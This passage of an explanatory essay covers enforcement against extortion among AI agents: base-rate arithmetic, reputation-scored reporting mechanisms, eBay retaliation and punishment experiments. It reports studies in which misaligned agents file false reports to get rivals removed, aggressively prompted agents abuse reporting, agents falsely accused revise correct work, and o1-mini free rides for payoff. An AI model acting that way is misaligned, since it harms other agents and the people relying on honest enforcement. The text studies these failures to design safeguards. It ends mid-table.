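Some agents may be easy to intimidate because they accept blame too readily. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines how agents damage correct work when somebody falsely accuses them of a fault. In its tests, the agent cannot access the evidence that would clear it, so the right response is to leave the work alone and ask for that evidence. An agent that apologises and changes its work might also pay a false accuser, who could then use the apology as a confession.

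### Why most of those punished may be innocent

An enforcement body can punish many innocent agents even if nobody lies to it. In a market of 1,000 agents where 2 per cent extort, there are 20 extortioners and 980 innocent agents. If the body punishes 80 per cent of the extortioners and 5 per cent of the innocent agents, it punishes 16 extortioners and 49 innocent agents. About three in four of those punished are innocent, because innocent agents greatly outnumber extortioners.

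| Whom the body examines | Extortioners flagged | Innocent agents flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 agents | 16 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 75% |
| 100 reported agents, including all 20 extortioners | 16 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 20% |
| The same 100, plus 400 innocent agents that others falsely reported | 16 of 20 | 24 of 480 | 60% |
| All 1,000 agents, twice, flagging only those that fail both times | About 13 of 20 | 2 or 3 of 980 | 16% |

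Honest reports help by directing the body to a group that contains more extortioners, and false reports undo this. Examining everyone twice also works well in theory, but the last row assumes that the mistakes in the two examinations are unrelated. Two judges built on the same language model would probably make many of the same mistakes.

Wrongful punishment also weakens deterrence. Suppose the enforcer punishes 80 per cent of extortioners and 5 per cent of innocent agents, with a sanction of 50. Extorting then adds (0.80 − 0.05) × 50 = 37.5 to an agent's expected losses. If false reports raise an innocent agent's chance of punishment to 40 per cent, extorting adds only 20, even though the enforcer still punishes 80 per cent of extortioners. If guilty and innocent agents are equally likely to be punished, the sanction gives them no reason not to extort.

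### False reports in three simulated markets

Ye and Steinhardt tested how enforcement works when some agents are willing to abuse it. They built three environments, each with rules adapted from real ones such as Meta's advertising standards:

- Marketing agents wrote social media posts about products, and 64 simulated users voted for their favourites.
- Chatbots competed in pairs to answer the same request, and five simulated users chose the better answer.
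- Fishing agents shared a lake in which the stock regrew each round but collapsed if they took too much.

The simulations ran for up to 15 rounds, with 16 to 64 agents in the first two environments and 4 to 20 in the fishery. Half of the agents were compliant and half misaligned. The researchers made one type of misaligned agent by fine-tuning a model on bad advice and insecure code, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated tasks. They fine-tuned its compliant counterparts on good advice and secure code. The other type of misaligned agent had a prompt with instructions to win at all costs and, in some versions, a suggestion to use the enforcement system to eliminate competitors.

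The first mechanism removed any agent that another agent reported, and a removed agent earned nothing from then on. The fine-tuned agents had never trained on reporting and were instructed to follow the rules. Even so, in the social media and chatbot environments, their reports were false much more often than those of compliant agents. The mechanism removed compliant agents there nearly as fast as misaligned ones. One misaligned agent reasoned that it should report a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition".

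In the fishery, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. An agent that overfishes reduces everyone's future catch, so a selfish agent has more reason to report the real offenders. When marketers or chatbots compete for votes, a selfish agent gains by removing any competitor, whether or not that competitor follows the rules. The fishery result is fairly encouraging for using reports against extortion, because targets also lose most to the agents that really extort them. However, an agent's competitors have no such reason to report it accurately.

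The fishery did much worse with agents whose prompt told them to win aggressively. These agents reported others indiscriminately and eliminated most of the agents within three rounds. More training on bad data also led to more false reports, but adding competitors made no clear difference. The main results held with a second model.

### Scoring the reporters

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four ways of making the mechanism harder to abuse. In the simplest, called Checked, a small language model reads the reported agent's actions from the last three rounds and the reason for the report. It removes the agent only if it finds a clear violation. A false reporter loses nothing and can try again in the next round. To deter this, another version called Backfire removes the reporter if the check rejects its report, but it punishes an honest mistake as harshly as deliberate abuse.

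The other two mechanisms give every agent a reliability score. Under RepVote, an agent with v valid reports and f false ones has a score of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A new agent therefore starts with a score of two thirds. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the reported agent, and the mechanism checks that agent when the total reaches two thirds. EscRepVote penalises repeated false reports more heavily by replacing f with 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f), so the first false report counts as three, the second as six and the third as nine. The table shows the effect on an agent that has filed only false reports.

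| False reports so far | RepVote score | Further reports needed to trigger a check | EscRepVote score | Further reports needed to trigger a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.17 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.10 | 7 |

Agents can also mix true and false reports to keep a respectable score. Under RepVote, an agent that files 100 reports can make 33 of them false without dropping below its starting score, if it files the true ones first. Under EscRepVote, it can make only five false.

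To compare the mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt plotted the share of violators removed against the share of compliant agents removed during each simulation. They converted each plot into a score, where removing agents at random would score 1. If the ratio between the two shares stayed constant, a score of 2 would mean that the mechanism removed violators at twice the rate of compliant agents. They calculated scores for 12 combinations of environment and misaligned agent.

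| Mechanism | Social media, fine-tuned agents | Chatbots, fine-tuned agents | Fishery, fine-tuned agents | Lowest of all 12 | Highest of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4.47 |

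No mechanism was best in every case. Backfire did best against agents explicitly told to abuse reports, because they filed so many false reports that they were removed. It did worse than chance with fine-tuned chatbots. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, so it is the safest choice for an operator that doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect.

The best mechanism removed half as many compliant agents as automatic removal did when both caught the same share of violators. In the social media environment with aggressively prompted agents, Backfire and EscRepVote had removed about the same share of violators by the end, but Backfire had removed roughly twice as many compliant agents.

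These results depend heavily on the judgement of language models. One model checked reports during the simulations, and another decided afterwards who had broken the rules. A stronger model agreed with the second model on 81 to 89 per cent of agents and found violations it had missed, so some removals that counted as wrongful may have been justified. The voters were also simulated, and nobody tried to trick the model that checked the reports. Half of the agents were misaligned, far more than the 2 per cent in the earlier example. In a market with few offenders, a larger share of the removed agents would probably be innocent.

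EscRepVote also has a weakness that 15 rounds were probably too few to reveal. After 200 reports, an honest agent that is wrong 5 per cent of the time will have filed 10 false ones. Its score is then 0.54, below that of a newcomer, and keeps falling towards zero. The agents that report most often, including a security company's agent that watches the whole market, would gradually lose their influence. The operator could let old mistakes expire, though this would also clear abusers' records.

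### Retaliation on eBay

Agents in these simulations never learned who had reported them, so they could not retaliate. On eBay, users could easily retaliate until spring 2007, because buyers and sellers rated each other and the site published each rating immediately. Bolton and colleagues analysed about 700,000 transactions and found that when both sides left a bad rating, the seller's came second in more than 85 per cent of cases. Sellers who gave a negative rating usually did so within a day if the buyer had given one first, but took about three days if the buyer's rating had been positive.

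On eBay, retaliation made up less than 1.2 per cent of the cases in which both buyer and seller left ratings, but the fear of it affected many more. Two thirds of rated users had a perfect record, whereas other researchers estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about a fifth of transactions. A retaliatory rating also gave the seller something to bargain with, because eBay would usually remove a rating only if both sides agreed.

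Bolton and colleagues compared two remedies for retaliatory ratings in a laboratory market with 192 students. The first hid both ratings until each side had had a chance to rate the other. It reduced the share of transactions in which buyers rated sellers from about 80 per cent to 68 per cent. The second added another rating that only buyers could give and that sellers could not see when they replied. It barely changed how often people left ratings, and it increased the total gains from trade by 27 per cent. Better information made good conduct more profitable for sellers, so sellers delivered higher quality.

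In 2007, eBay adopted the second remedy. Sellers saw only the average of these new ratings, and only after receiving at least ten. About 15 per cent of buyers who gave the lowest possible average still left a positive public rating. Sellers gave these buyers a negative rating in return in 0.4 per cent of cases, compared with 47 per cent when the buyer's public rating was also negative. In 2008, eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative or neutral ratings.

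That change protects honest complaints, but it leaves sellers with no way to answer a buyer who threatens a bad rating to get a refund. Buyers in the laboratory market had no opportunity to cheat, so the experiment could not measure this risk. Bolton and colleagues thought the risk was minor on eBay, where buyers pay before sellers ship. It could be more serious among AI agents, because one buyer's agent could make the same threat to thousands of sellers.

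### Punishing those who punish or cooperate

Experiments on public goods games show how much retaliation can damage enforcement. Members of a group choose how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone, and each member earns the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. In many versions, players can then pay to reduce one another's earnings, which usually increases contributions.

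Nikiforakis, in *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games* (2008), let punished players retaliate, and they did so after about a quarter of punishments. Contributors became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than in a version without punishment. As on eBay, much of the damage came from people who stopped punishing because they expected retaliation.

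Some people punish those who contribute generously. In *Antisocial punishment across societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a public goods game with 16 groups of participants around the world. In some places people punished only low contributors, while in others they punished high contributors just as much. This antisocial punishment sometimes cancelled out the benefit of allowing punishment. It was more common in countries where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak.

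Revenge may partly explain the punishment of contributors, because free riders often suspect that high contributors punished them. But a later analysis, *Who punishes*, found that free riders punish contributors less often than they punish other free riders, and that the pattern is similar across cities.

The variation between societies matters more for AI agents than any average rate. If a marketplace gives every agent the power to punish, its operators cannot assume that agents will use it against offenders, and would need to test the agents that trade there. A central body makes retaliation harder because the target of a report does not have to know who filed it. But anonymity also protects false reporters, unless the body keeps a record of who filed each report.

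### When the enforcer is the extortioner

An enforcement body can make the same threat as a false reporter and has a much better chance of carrying it out. In the earlier law merchant example, a clean record was worth 7.2 to a trader. A corrupt judge able to enter false judgments could demand almost that much to leave the record clean.

The sociologist Charles Tilly compared European states to protection rackets in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985). He described a racketeer as someone who creates a danger and then charges for protection from it, whereas a legitimate protector has little control over the danger and charges no more than competitors do. By this standard, governments have often acted as racketeers, because they invented or provoked the threats they taxed their subjects to fight. The comparison suggests that a marketplace operator does the same if it makes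 false reports easy to file and then sells accused agents a faster hearing, since it is charging for protection from a danger it helped to create.

An operator that keeps forfeited deposits can profit from wrongful findings even if nobody bribes it. If the deposit is 50 and the fee is 0.5 per trade, one wrongful finding earns the operator as much as 100 trades. Sending forfeited deposits to an unrelated party would remove this incentive. The judge in the law merchant model has less incentive to make wrongful findings because the judge's income comes from traders who pay to consult the records, and they would have little reason to keep paying for records they could not trust.

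A captured enforcer serves the interests of those it is supposed to control. If one large seller brings in 30 per cent of an operator's fees, the operator has a reason to dismiss complaints against that seller and take complaints about its competitors seriously. The large seller then has almost no chance of being sanctioned, whatever the published rules are.

Competition between enforcers might limit both problems. If moving to another marketplace costs an agent 30, its current one can extort at most about 30 from it. But competition can make matters worse. In *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (2012), Konrad and Skaperdas model a population that needs protection from bandits. Self-governing groups would serve it best but are hard to sustain, and rulers who provide protection for profit tend to replace them. When several rulers compete, they spend resources fighting one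 another. The fighting can use up everything that shared protection saves and leave people no better off, or even worse off, than without a state.

Marketplaces compete for customers rather than territory, so they may avoid most of that waste. But their customers include extortioners, who will prefer a lenient enforcer. Having several enforcers also makes honest reporting harder. A target has to find out which one has power over the extortioner, and complaints about the same extortioner may look like isolated disputes if they are spread across five marketplaces.

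### Safeguards that can silence honest reports

A penalty for false reports is the most direct protection against them. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes one for reports of collusion among agents. A reporter puts down a deposit and loses it if the system rejects the report. The system accepts a report only if the accused agents' later behaviour matches it. This suits collusion that continues, but an extortioner could behave well after the report so that its target loses the deposit. The proposal also gives no reward to an agent that reports collusion only after it has taken place. A similar rule for extortion would give targets less reason to report once they had paid.

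The right size of deposit depends on how accurate the body is, and if it is too inaccurate, no deposit will deter false reports without also deterring honest ones. In the first reporting example above, the shop expected to gain 9 by reporting and to lose 6.5, with an even chance that the body would uphold its report. A deposit above 5 would keep it silent. If a dishonest competitor would gain 100 from the shop's removal, pays 2 to file a report and succeeds 5 per cent of the time, a deposit of about 3.2 is enough to deter it. A deposit between 3.2 and 5 therefore stops the false report without silencing the shop. If false reports succeeded 20 per cent of the time, deterring the competitor would take a deposit of more than 22.5, and the shop would never report.

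An appeal gives innocent agents a second chance to be cleared. Suppose all 16 extortioners and 49 innocent agents in the base-rate example appeal, and 80 per cent of the innocent and 10 per cent of the guilty are cleared. About 14 extortioners and 10 innocent agents remain, so the innocent share falls from 75 to 40 per cent. But the target may have to defend its evidence twice and wait longer for compensation, and the extortioner may have more time to retaliate.

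The body also has to decide whether to suspend the accused during the appeal. If it does, a false report can still keep a competitor out of the market for the busiest week of the year. If it doesn't, an extortioner can empty its account and disappear. Freezing the deposit while letting the accused go on trading would reduce both risks, at least for offences that do not put other agents in immediate danger.

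Publishing decisions makes capture easier to detect, because outsiders can compare how often the body upholds complaints against large and small sellers. But it also shows extortioners what kind of evidence fails, and case details may identify the agent that reported. The body could leave out names and publish decisions in batches, much as eBay waited for ten ratings before showing an average.

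## Who bears the cost of punishment and how it emerges

Investigating reports and hearing appeals cost money, and so does punishing an extortioner when there is no enforcement body. Most of the benefit goes to agents that paid nothing, so each agent has a reason to let others pay.

Suppose 20 agents trade in a market where an extortioner could threaten any of them next. Punishing the extortioner costs 5 and makes it stop, which is worth 3 to each agent. An agent that punishes alone loses 2, while the other 19 gain 3 each. If every agent leaves the punishing to others for this reason, nobody punishes, and the group misses a total benefit of 60 that would have cost 5. A levy of 0.25 on each agent would pay for the punishment and leave each one 2.75 better off.

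Collecting the levy raises the same problem. An agent that keeps its 0.25 still gets the benefit of 3 as long as the others pay. This is second-order free riding, or benefiting from the deterrence that others' punishment provides without sharing its cost. Standard analyses seem to show that second-order free riding prevents punishment alone from sustaining cooperation. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) disputes this conclusion.

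Even a larger benefit may not lead anyone to punish. If each agent gained 6, an agent would come out ahead by punishing even if it acted alone, but it would still prefer somebody else to do it. If all 20 decide independently, and each punishes with the probability that makes acting and waiting equally good for it, nobody punishes about 83 per cent of the time. With only two agents, the figure is 69 per cent.

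Groups can avoid this if one member is the obvious punisher. In *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) ran a laboratory experiment that varied how much punishing cost different people. Without discussing it, groups left punishment to their strongest member, even when that member lost money by punishing. In a market of AI agents, the obvious punisher may be a principal that runs several of them. A principal that runs two of the 20 agents gains 6 from a punishment that costs 5, so it has a reason to punish even if nobody helps.

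### Punishing those who do not punish

The classic answer to second-order free riding is to also punish those who fail to punish. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, modelled groups whose members interact repeatedly and can give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. In the model, strategies with higher payoffs become more common.

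Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that punishment can spread at first if punishers gain more than they lose by punishing, but it cannot get beyond a modest frequency. Cooperators who don't punish get the same protection without those losses, so they do better than the punishers. But strategies that also punish anyone who fails to punish, which Boyd and Richerson call moralistic, can be stable if the penalties are large enough.

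Suppose all 20 members of a group follow a moralistic rule, which requires them to fine anyone who commits an offense or refuses to punish an offender. Fining somebody 1 costs the punisher 0.3. A member who commits an offense loses 19 in fines. A member who refuses to punish an offender saves 0.3 but also loses 19, so nobody has a reason to do either.

This calculation doesn't depend on what the rule requires. The fines would support any conduct that costs a member less than 19, even conduct that helps nobody, which explains the words "or anything else" in the title. A rule against extortion can be stable, but so can a rule that everyone must pay the largest agent what it asks and punish those who refuse. Once established, extortion could therefore be as hard to remove as a rule against it.

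In simulations in *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* (2012), some players punished defectors and others punished cooperators. Either kind of punishment could stop the punished behavior from spreading when it otherwise would have. Developers who teach agents to enforce existing norms would therefore need to check what those norms are.

Moralistic punishment also requires members to punish anyone who fails to punish a non-punisher, then anyone who fails to punish that person, and so on. Henrich and Boyd avoid this endless series by assuming that people tend slightly to copy whatever is common. A slight tendency can be enough because refusing to punish saves so little when offences are rare. If one round in 100 has an offence, a non-punisher in the example saves 0.003 a round. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) relies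 on the same fact in a model of competing groups. Punishers' disadvantage within a group almost disappears once most members behave well, so competition between groups can outweigh it, even in large groups whose members meet only once.

None of this explains how punishment starts. A lone punisher among 19 offenders loses 5.7 a round and probably changes nothing. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) point out in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* that a lone punisher would die out in most models, but that people usually punish free riders together when it is worth doing. In their model, players first signal that they are willing to punish, then punish only if enough others have signalled. According to Scientific American, signalling lowers a player's payoff only slightly, but enough that bluffing leaves the player worse off.

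In the market of 20, a quorum of two would be enough, because each agent would pay 2.5 and gain 3, for a net gain of 0.5. A willing agent that finds no partner loses only the cost of its signal. Software agents could easily form a quorum with signed, conditional pledges ("I will pay 2.5 if one other agent does"). However, an agent that expects two others to pledge still has an incentive to free ride, because it gets the full 3 by staying quiet.

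### Freedom to stay out

Punishers can also begin to spread if people are free to stay out of the shared activity. *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) models a population of 100. In each round, five random players can join a common project or stay out and earn 1. Those who join either contribute 1 or defect by contributing nothing. The project triples the contributions and divides the result equally among everyone who joined. Punishers contribute and then fine each defector 1, and they lose 0.3 themselves for each fine. The table gives the payoffs if all five join.

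| Who joins | Punishers earn | Cooperators who don't punish earn | Defectors earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five contributors of either kind | 2 | 2 | – |
| Five defectors | – | – | 0 |
| Four cooperators, one defector | – | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Four punishers, one defector | 1.1 | – | −1.6 |
| One punisher, four defectors | −1.6 | – | −0.4 |

If everyone must join the game, a population of defectors stays that way. A new punisher earns −1.6 while the defectors around it earn −0.4, so nobody copies it. But if players can opt out, abstainers earn 1 and defectors earn 0, so abstainers replace defectors. Once most players abstain, the few contributors who play together earn 2 each, so contributing spreads.

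If these contributors don't punish, defectors soon take over again and the cycle repeats. If they do punish, defectors can't invade. But punishers and ordinary cooperators earn the same when nobody defects, so cooperators can still replace punishers by chance, which biologists call neutral drift. The population then has nobody left to stop defectors.

Hauert and colleagues calculated how often a single newcomer takes over the whole population:

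| Established players | Newcomer | Chance of taking over |
|---|---|---|
| Defectors | Abstainer | 25% |
| Abstainers | Cooperator or punisher | 7% |
| Cooperators | Defector | 8% |
| Punishers | Cooperator | 1% |

Populations of punishers last longest because only random drift can displace them. In the long run, the population consists almost entirely of punishers 72 per cent of the time, of cooperators 14 per cent, of abstainers 9 per cent and of defectors 5 per cent. When everyone has to join, it consists of defectors almost always.

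Punishing more kinds of behaviour does not necessarily help. When punishers also fined players for staying out, the punishers' share fell from 72 to 40 per cent, because the fines made it harder for punishers to get established. Fining cooperators for not punishing made little difference, because their failure to punish can be seen only when there is a defector to punish, and cooperators, defectors and punishers were seldom present together.

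Boyd and Matthew (2007) stress in a commentary that the result requires abstainers who neither produce nor consume the common benefit. Staying out must also yield more than a project in which everyone defects and less than one in which everyone contributes. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* reports that, in a related model, the option to abstain increased cooperation only within a certain range of payoffs for staying out, and only in fairly large groups. Hauert (2010) adds that when players often try strategies at random, cooperators who don't punish become the most common type, though they still depend on the punishers, and the option to abstain no longer matters much.

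These conditions fit some extortion among AI agents better than others. An agent that can sell elsewhere can stay out of a marketplace full of extortioners, and enforcement might then develop in a new marketplace that starts small, but the shop threatened with junk orders can't avoid extortioners this way.

### Individual punishers or a common fund

The levy of 0.25 is an example of pool punishment, in which agents contribute in advance to a body that punishes offenders. In peer punishment, individual agents punish offenders at their own expense. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, compared the two in a similar game that players could opt out of. Players who supported the pool paid 0.7 into it before each project, whether or not anyone later defected. Peer punishers paid 0.7 for each defector they fined.

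Unlike peer punishment, a pool reveals second-order free riders before anyone commits an offence. Someone who never punishes looks just like a peer punisher as long as everyone behaves well, but anyone who has not paid into a pool can be identified at once. In a group of five with four supporters, the fifth member saves 0.7 by contributing to the project but not to the pool, but loses 2.8 if the pool also fines non-payers.

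Sigmund and colleagues give formulas for the long-run shares when players always copy those who earn more and rarely experiment. For a population of 100, they work out as follows:

| Punishment available | Do second-order free riders pay fines? | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Pool only | No | Pool punishers 14%; cooperators, defectors and abstainers 29% each |
| Pool only | Yes | Pool punishers 100% |
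| Peer only | No | Peer punishers 94% |
| Peer only | Yes | Peer punishers 94% |
| Both | No | Peer punishers 95%, pool punishers 0.3% |
| Both | Yes | Pool punishers 100% |

Pool punishment therefore displaces peer punishment only if the pool also fines those who do not fund it, including peer punishers. Without those fines, each participant does better by letting others contribute the 0.7 to the pool. If nobody can stay out of the project, defectors take over under either system.

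Pool punishment is more stable than peer punishment, but it leaves players with less. Once everyone behaves, peer punishers earn 2 a round, while pool punishers earn 1.3 because they keep paying for enforcement they seldom use. Pool punishment can also emerge in a narrower range of conditions. If players could earn 1.5 by staying out of the project, peer punishment could still emerge but pool punishment could not, because players would earn more by staying out than by joining and paying for the pool.

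In the market of 20 agents, too, a levy makes punishment certain but is expensive when extortioners are rare. A levy of 0.25 a round on each agent costs the group 5 every round. If an extortioner needs punishing only once in ten rounds, volunteers who punish when necessary would spend an average of 0.5 a round between them. The levy still leaves the group better off than no enforcement if deterrence is worth more than 5 a round.

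The model omits several things that could overturn its result. Sigmund and colleagues do not explain how the players set up a pool, and they acknowledge that they ignore reputation, repeated dealings and the question of "who guards the guardians". They also leave out the punishment of contributors, which happens in some societies. Sasaki (2013), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation*, starts with an institution already in place. He finds that if its penalties are large enough to make both cooperation and defection stable when everyone must take part, letting people opt out eventually leads to cooperation.

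A marketplace can avoid chasing non-payers by including the levy in its trading fee, so that any agent that wants to trade has to pay. Under the law merchant, only traders who had paid for a query could bring a complaint. Both methods give each agent a private benefit in return for paying. They work less well when the benefit can't be withheld from non-payers, as when an extortioner who would have threatened payers and non-payers alike disappears.

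### Moving to groups that punish

People in laboratory experiments also tend to choose communities with sanctions. In the best-known experiment on this, published in 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach placed 84 people in groups of 12 for 30 rounds. Each round, everyone chose between a community with sanctions and one without. They then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put in their community's common pot, which grew by 60 per cent and was shared equally among its members. Everyone then got another 20 tokens. Members of the community with sanctions could spend these on one another, and each token spent either added one token to another member's earnings or took away three.

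Free riding is profitable in such a game unless enough people punish it. In a community of 12, someone who keeps all 20 tokens instead of contributing them gains 17.3. The other 11 members can cancel this gain by spending six punishment tokens, or about half a token each. Each member therefore gives up little if all 11 take part, but any one of them does better by leaving the punishment to the rest.

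Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment exactly in seven European laboratories, with 144 people in each (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*). The table shows the last round.

| Laboratory | Chose sanctions | Contribution with sanctions | Earnings with sanctions | Earnings without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 93% | 19.3 | 51.4 | 41.9 |
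| Bologna | 81% | 16.1 | 48.0 | 41.8 |
| Nuremberg | 88% | 18.9 | 50.6 | 42.0 |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 | 42.6 | 41.3 |
| Utrecht | 92% | 18.2 | 49.1 | 41.3 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 | 50.1 | 41.2 |

Lo Iacono and colleagues count this as a full replication in five laboratories. Oxford and Warsaw did not meet their criteria because earnings were not reliably higher under sanctions, and in Oxford fewer than the required 75 per cent of participants chose sanctions. Valencia's success is surprising because participants under sanctions contributed only about half of their tokens, yet nearly everyone still chose sanctions.

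The migration is good evidence that people will accept sanctions once they can see that sanctions raise earnings. Participants saw the average earnings in both communities before each choice, so they did not need to work out the benefits in advance. Hauert and colleagues note that many people were reluctant at first and took several rounds to accept sanctions. Earnings also depend on how long the game lasts. Sigmund and colleagues point out that in many early experiments of six to ten rounds, punishment made people more cooperative but reduced their overall earnings.

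The experiment concerns free riding, not extortion. Members could punish only people who had chosen to join them, so the result does not apply to extortioners who threaten a marketplace from outside.

### Programs that learn to punish

The players in these models copy whoever earns more. Programs trained by reinforcement learning instead learn from their own rewards, which makes it hard for them to learn a punishment that also hurts the punisher. The punisher's loss is immediate, while any benefit comes later and goes mostly to others. Researchers have often dealt with this by adding a reward for the act of punishing.

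In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) trained agents to gather berries, some of them poisonous. The poison took effect later, so agents had trouble connecting the harm with the berry. They learned to avoid poisonous berries better when eating them was taboo and other agents punished those who did, because the penalty came soon enough for them to connect it with the berry.

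The same delay prevents a simple learner from noticing that giving in to extortion attracts more of it. A prompt penalty for paying might therefore teach a target not to pay. This is an inference from the berry experiment, which involved no threats. The penalty would also fall on an agent that had just been extorted.

Köster and colleagues then added a taboo on a harmless berry, which raised the agents' overall returns. A pointless rule gives agents more practice at enforcing and obeying rules, which they can apply to a rule that matters. Extortion may be too rare in a marketplace for agents to learn enforcement from it alone, so practice with ordinary rules, such as delivery deadlines, could help. The benefit has to outweigh the time and penalties spent on trivial offences.

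However, according to *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023), the punisher in that study could take resources from the agent it punished. Punishing then leaves the punisher no worse off, and second-order free riding mostly disappears. In the market of 20, a bounty of more than 2 would have the same effect because it would cover a lone punisher's loss. The study is therefore stronger evidence that agents can learn to enforce a rule than that they will enforce it when doing so leaves them worse off.

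In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave their agents a different motive, a reward for punishing in line with the group. Each agent could see every sanction in the population but otherwise learned alone, and one part of it learned to predict which conduct the others approved or disapproved of. Norms emerged in populations that contained such agents, and Vinitsky and colleagues examined when these norms made everyone better off.

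An agent like this needs no central list of rules, which would suit an open market where sanctions may be the only information everyone can see. But it also reproduces the assumption behind Boyd and Richerson's result that punishment can sustain harmful norms as well as useful ones. An agent that follows the crowd will help enforce either kind, and a group of extortioners could try to create a harmful norm by visibly punishing agents that refuse to pay.

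Dasgupta and Musolesi studied learning agents that can also choose their partners. They distinguish direct punishment, in which an agent punishes its own partner, from third-party punishment, in which it punishes another agent for what that agent did to someone else. A victim that punishes its extortioner is using direct punishment, while an uninvolved agent that punishes the shop's extortioner would be a third party.

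Direct punishment alone promoted cooperation, and it worked better when agents could build reputations and choose partners. Third-party punishment eventually led to more cooperation than direct punishment, and using both produced the most cooperation in the shortest time. But agents earned the most in total when they used direct punishment. Punishment reduces the earnings of both the punisher and the offender, which probably explains part of why the most cooperative population did not earn the most.

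When agents can choose their partners, punishing a cheat can help the punisher attract better ones. Punishment is expensive and visible, so it can show that the punisher is dependable. In the market of 20, a punisher whose reputation brought it more than 2 in extra business would gain overall. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that third parties may benefit more in this way than victims do, because observers tend to see punishment by the victim as revenge. But competition for partners also gives agents a reason to punish honest rivals and damage their standing.

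All three studies are about compliance with a rule or cooperation in a social dilemma. No agent in them learned to extort another and was then punished for it.

### Language models that can pay to punish

Language models have habits from their training data, so they may punish without learning to do so in the game. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adapting the experiment of Gürerk and colleagues. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, choosing each round between a group with sanctions and one without. Contributions and sanctions worked as in the original. The prompts suggested no goal, and the agents got new labels every round and could not talk to each other. Full cooperation would have earned each agent 52 tokens a round, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

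The last column below is a rough estimate of each model's loss from punishment, calculated as the difference between what its contributions should have earned and what it earned. This works because a reward moves one token from one agent to another, while each punishment token destroys four in total.

| Model | Contribution (of 20) | Chose sanctions | Contributed 5 or less | Earnings per round | Lost to punishment |
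|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 37.0 | 10.6 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 43.7 | 1.9 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 43.5 | 2.1 |
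| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 | 3.4 |

The first four models answer without a separate reasoning stage, and none of them free rode in this sense. The reasoning models contributed less on average, and o1-mini gradually moved towards contributing nothing. In its explanations, it often wrote that this would maximise its own payoff. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not by itself produce cooperation and can hinder it.

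The evidence that reasoning has a general effect is weaker than the title suggests. With medium reasoning, o3-mini always joined the group with sanctions and never free-rode. The results for o1-preview and o3-mini with high reasoning come from one run each, and the others from five. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

Willingness to punish does a group little good if its members lose more by punishing each other than they gain by cooperating. With high reasoning, o3-mini contributed more than half of its tokens but earned less than it would have if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o contributed about as much, punished almost nobody and earned the most of any model.

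The human participants punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded. For every model, the ratio of punishments to rewards was below 0.9, and for three of the four models without a reasoning stage it was 0.06 or less. Preferring rewards may work when everyone is fairly cooperative, but it is a poor defence against extortion, because rewarding an agent for not doing harm is close to giving it what it demands.

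This design isolates the willingness to punish for the group's sake. Because agents got new labels every round, they could not build a reputation for toughness or expect a particular offender to remember the fine. This makes the design a hard test of second-order free riding, since punishers in real marketplaces would usually have more to gain.

Two 2026 studies described earlier provide less evidence about who bears the burden of punishment. Models in CoopEval readily defected against partners that had just defected, but defecting was also the selfish choice, so their behavior did not show that they would give anything up to punish. In Ye and Steinhardt's markets, an honest reporter never had to pay a fee for everyone's benefit.

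### When disciplining emerges

Each condition in the table gives agents less reason to leave punishment to others. The second column applies each condition to the market where punishing costs 5 and gives each of 20 agents a benefit of 3.

| Condition | In the market of 20 | Evidence | Conduct studied |
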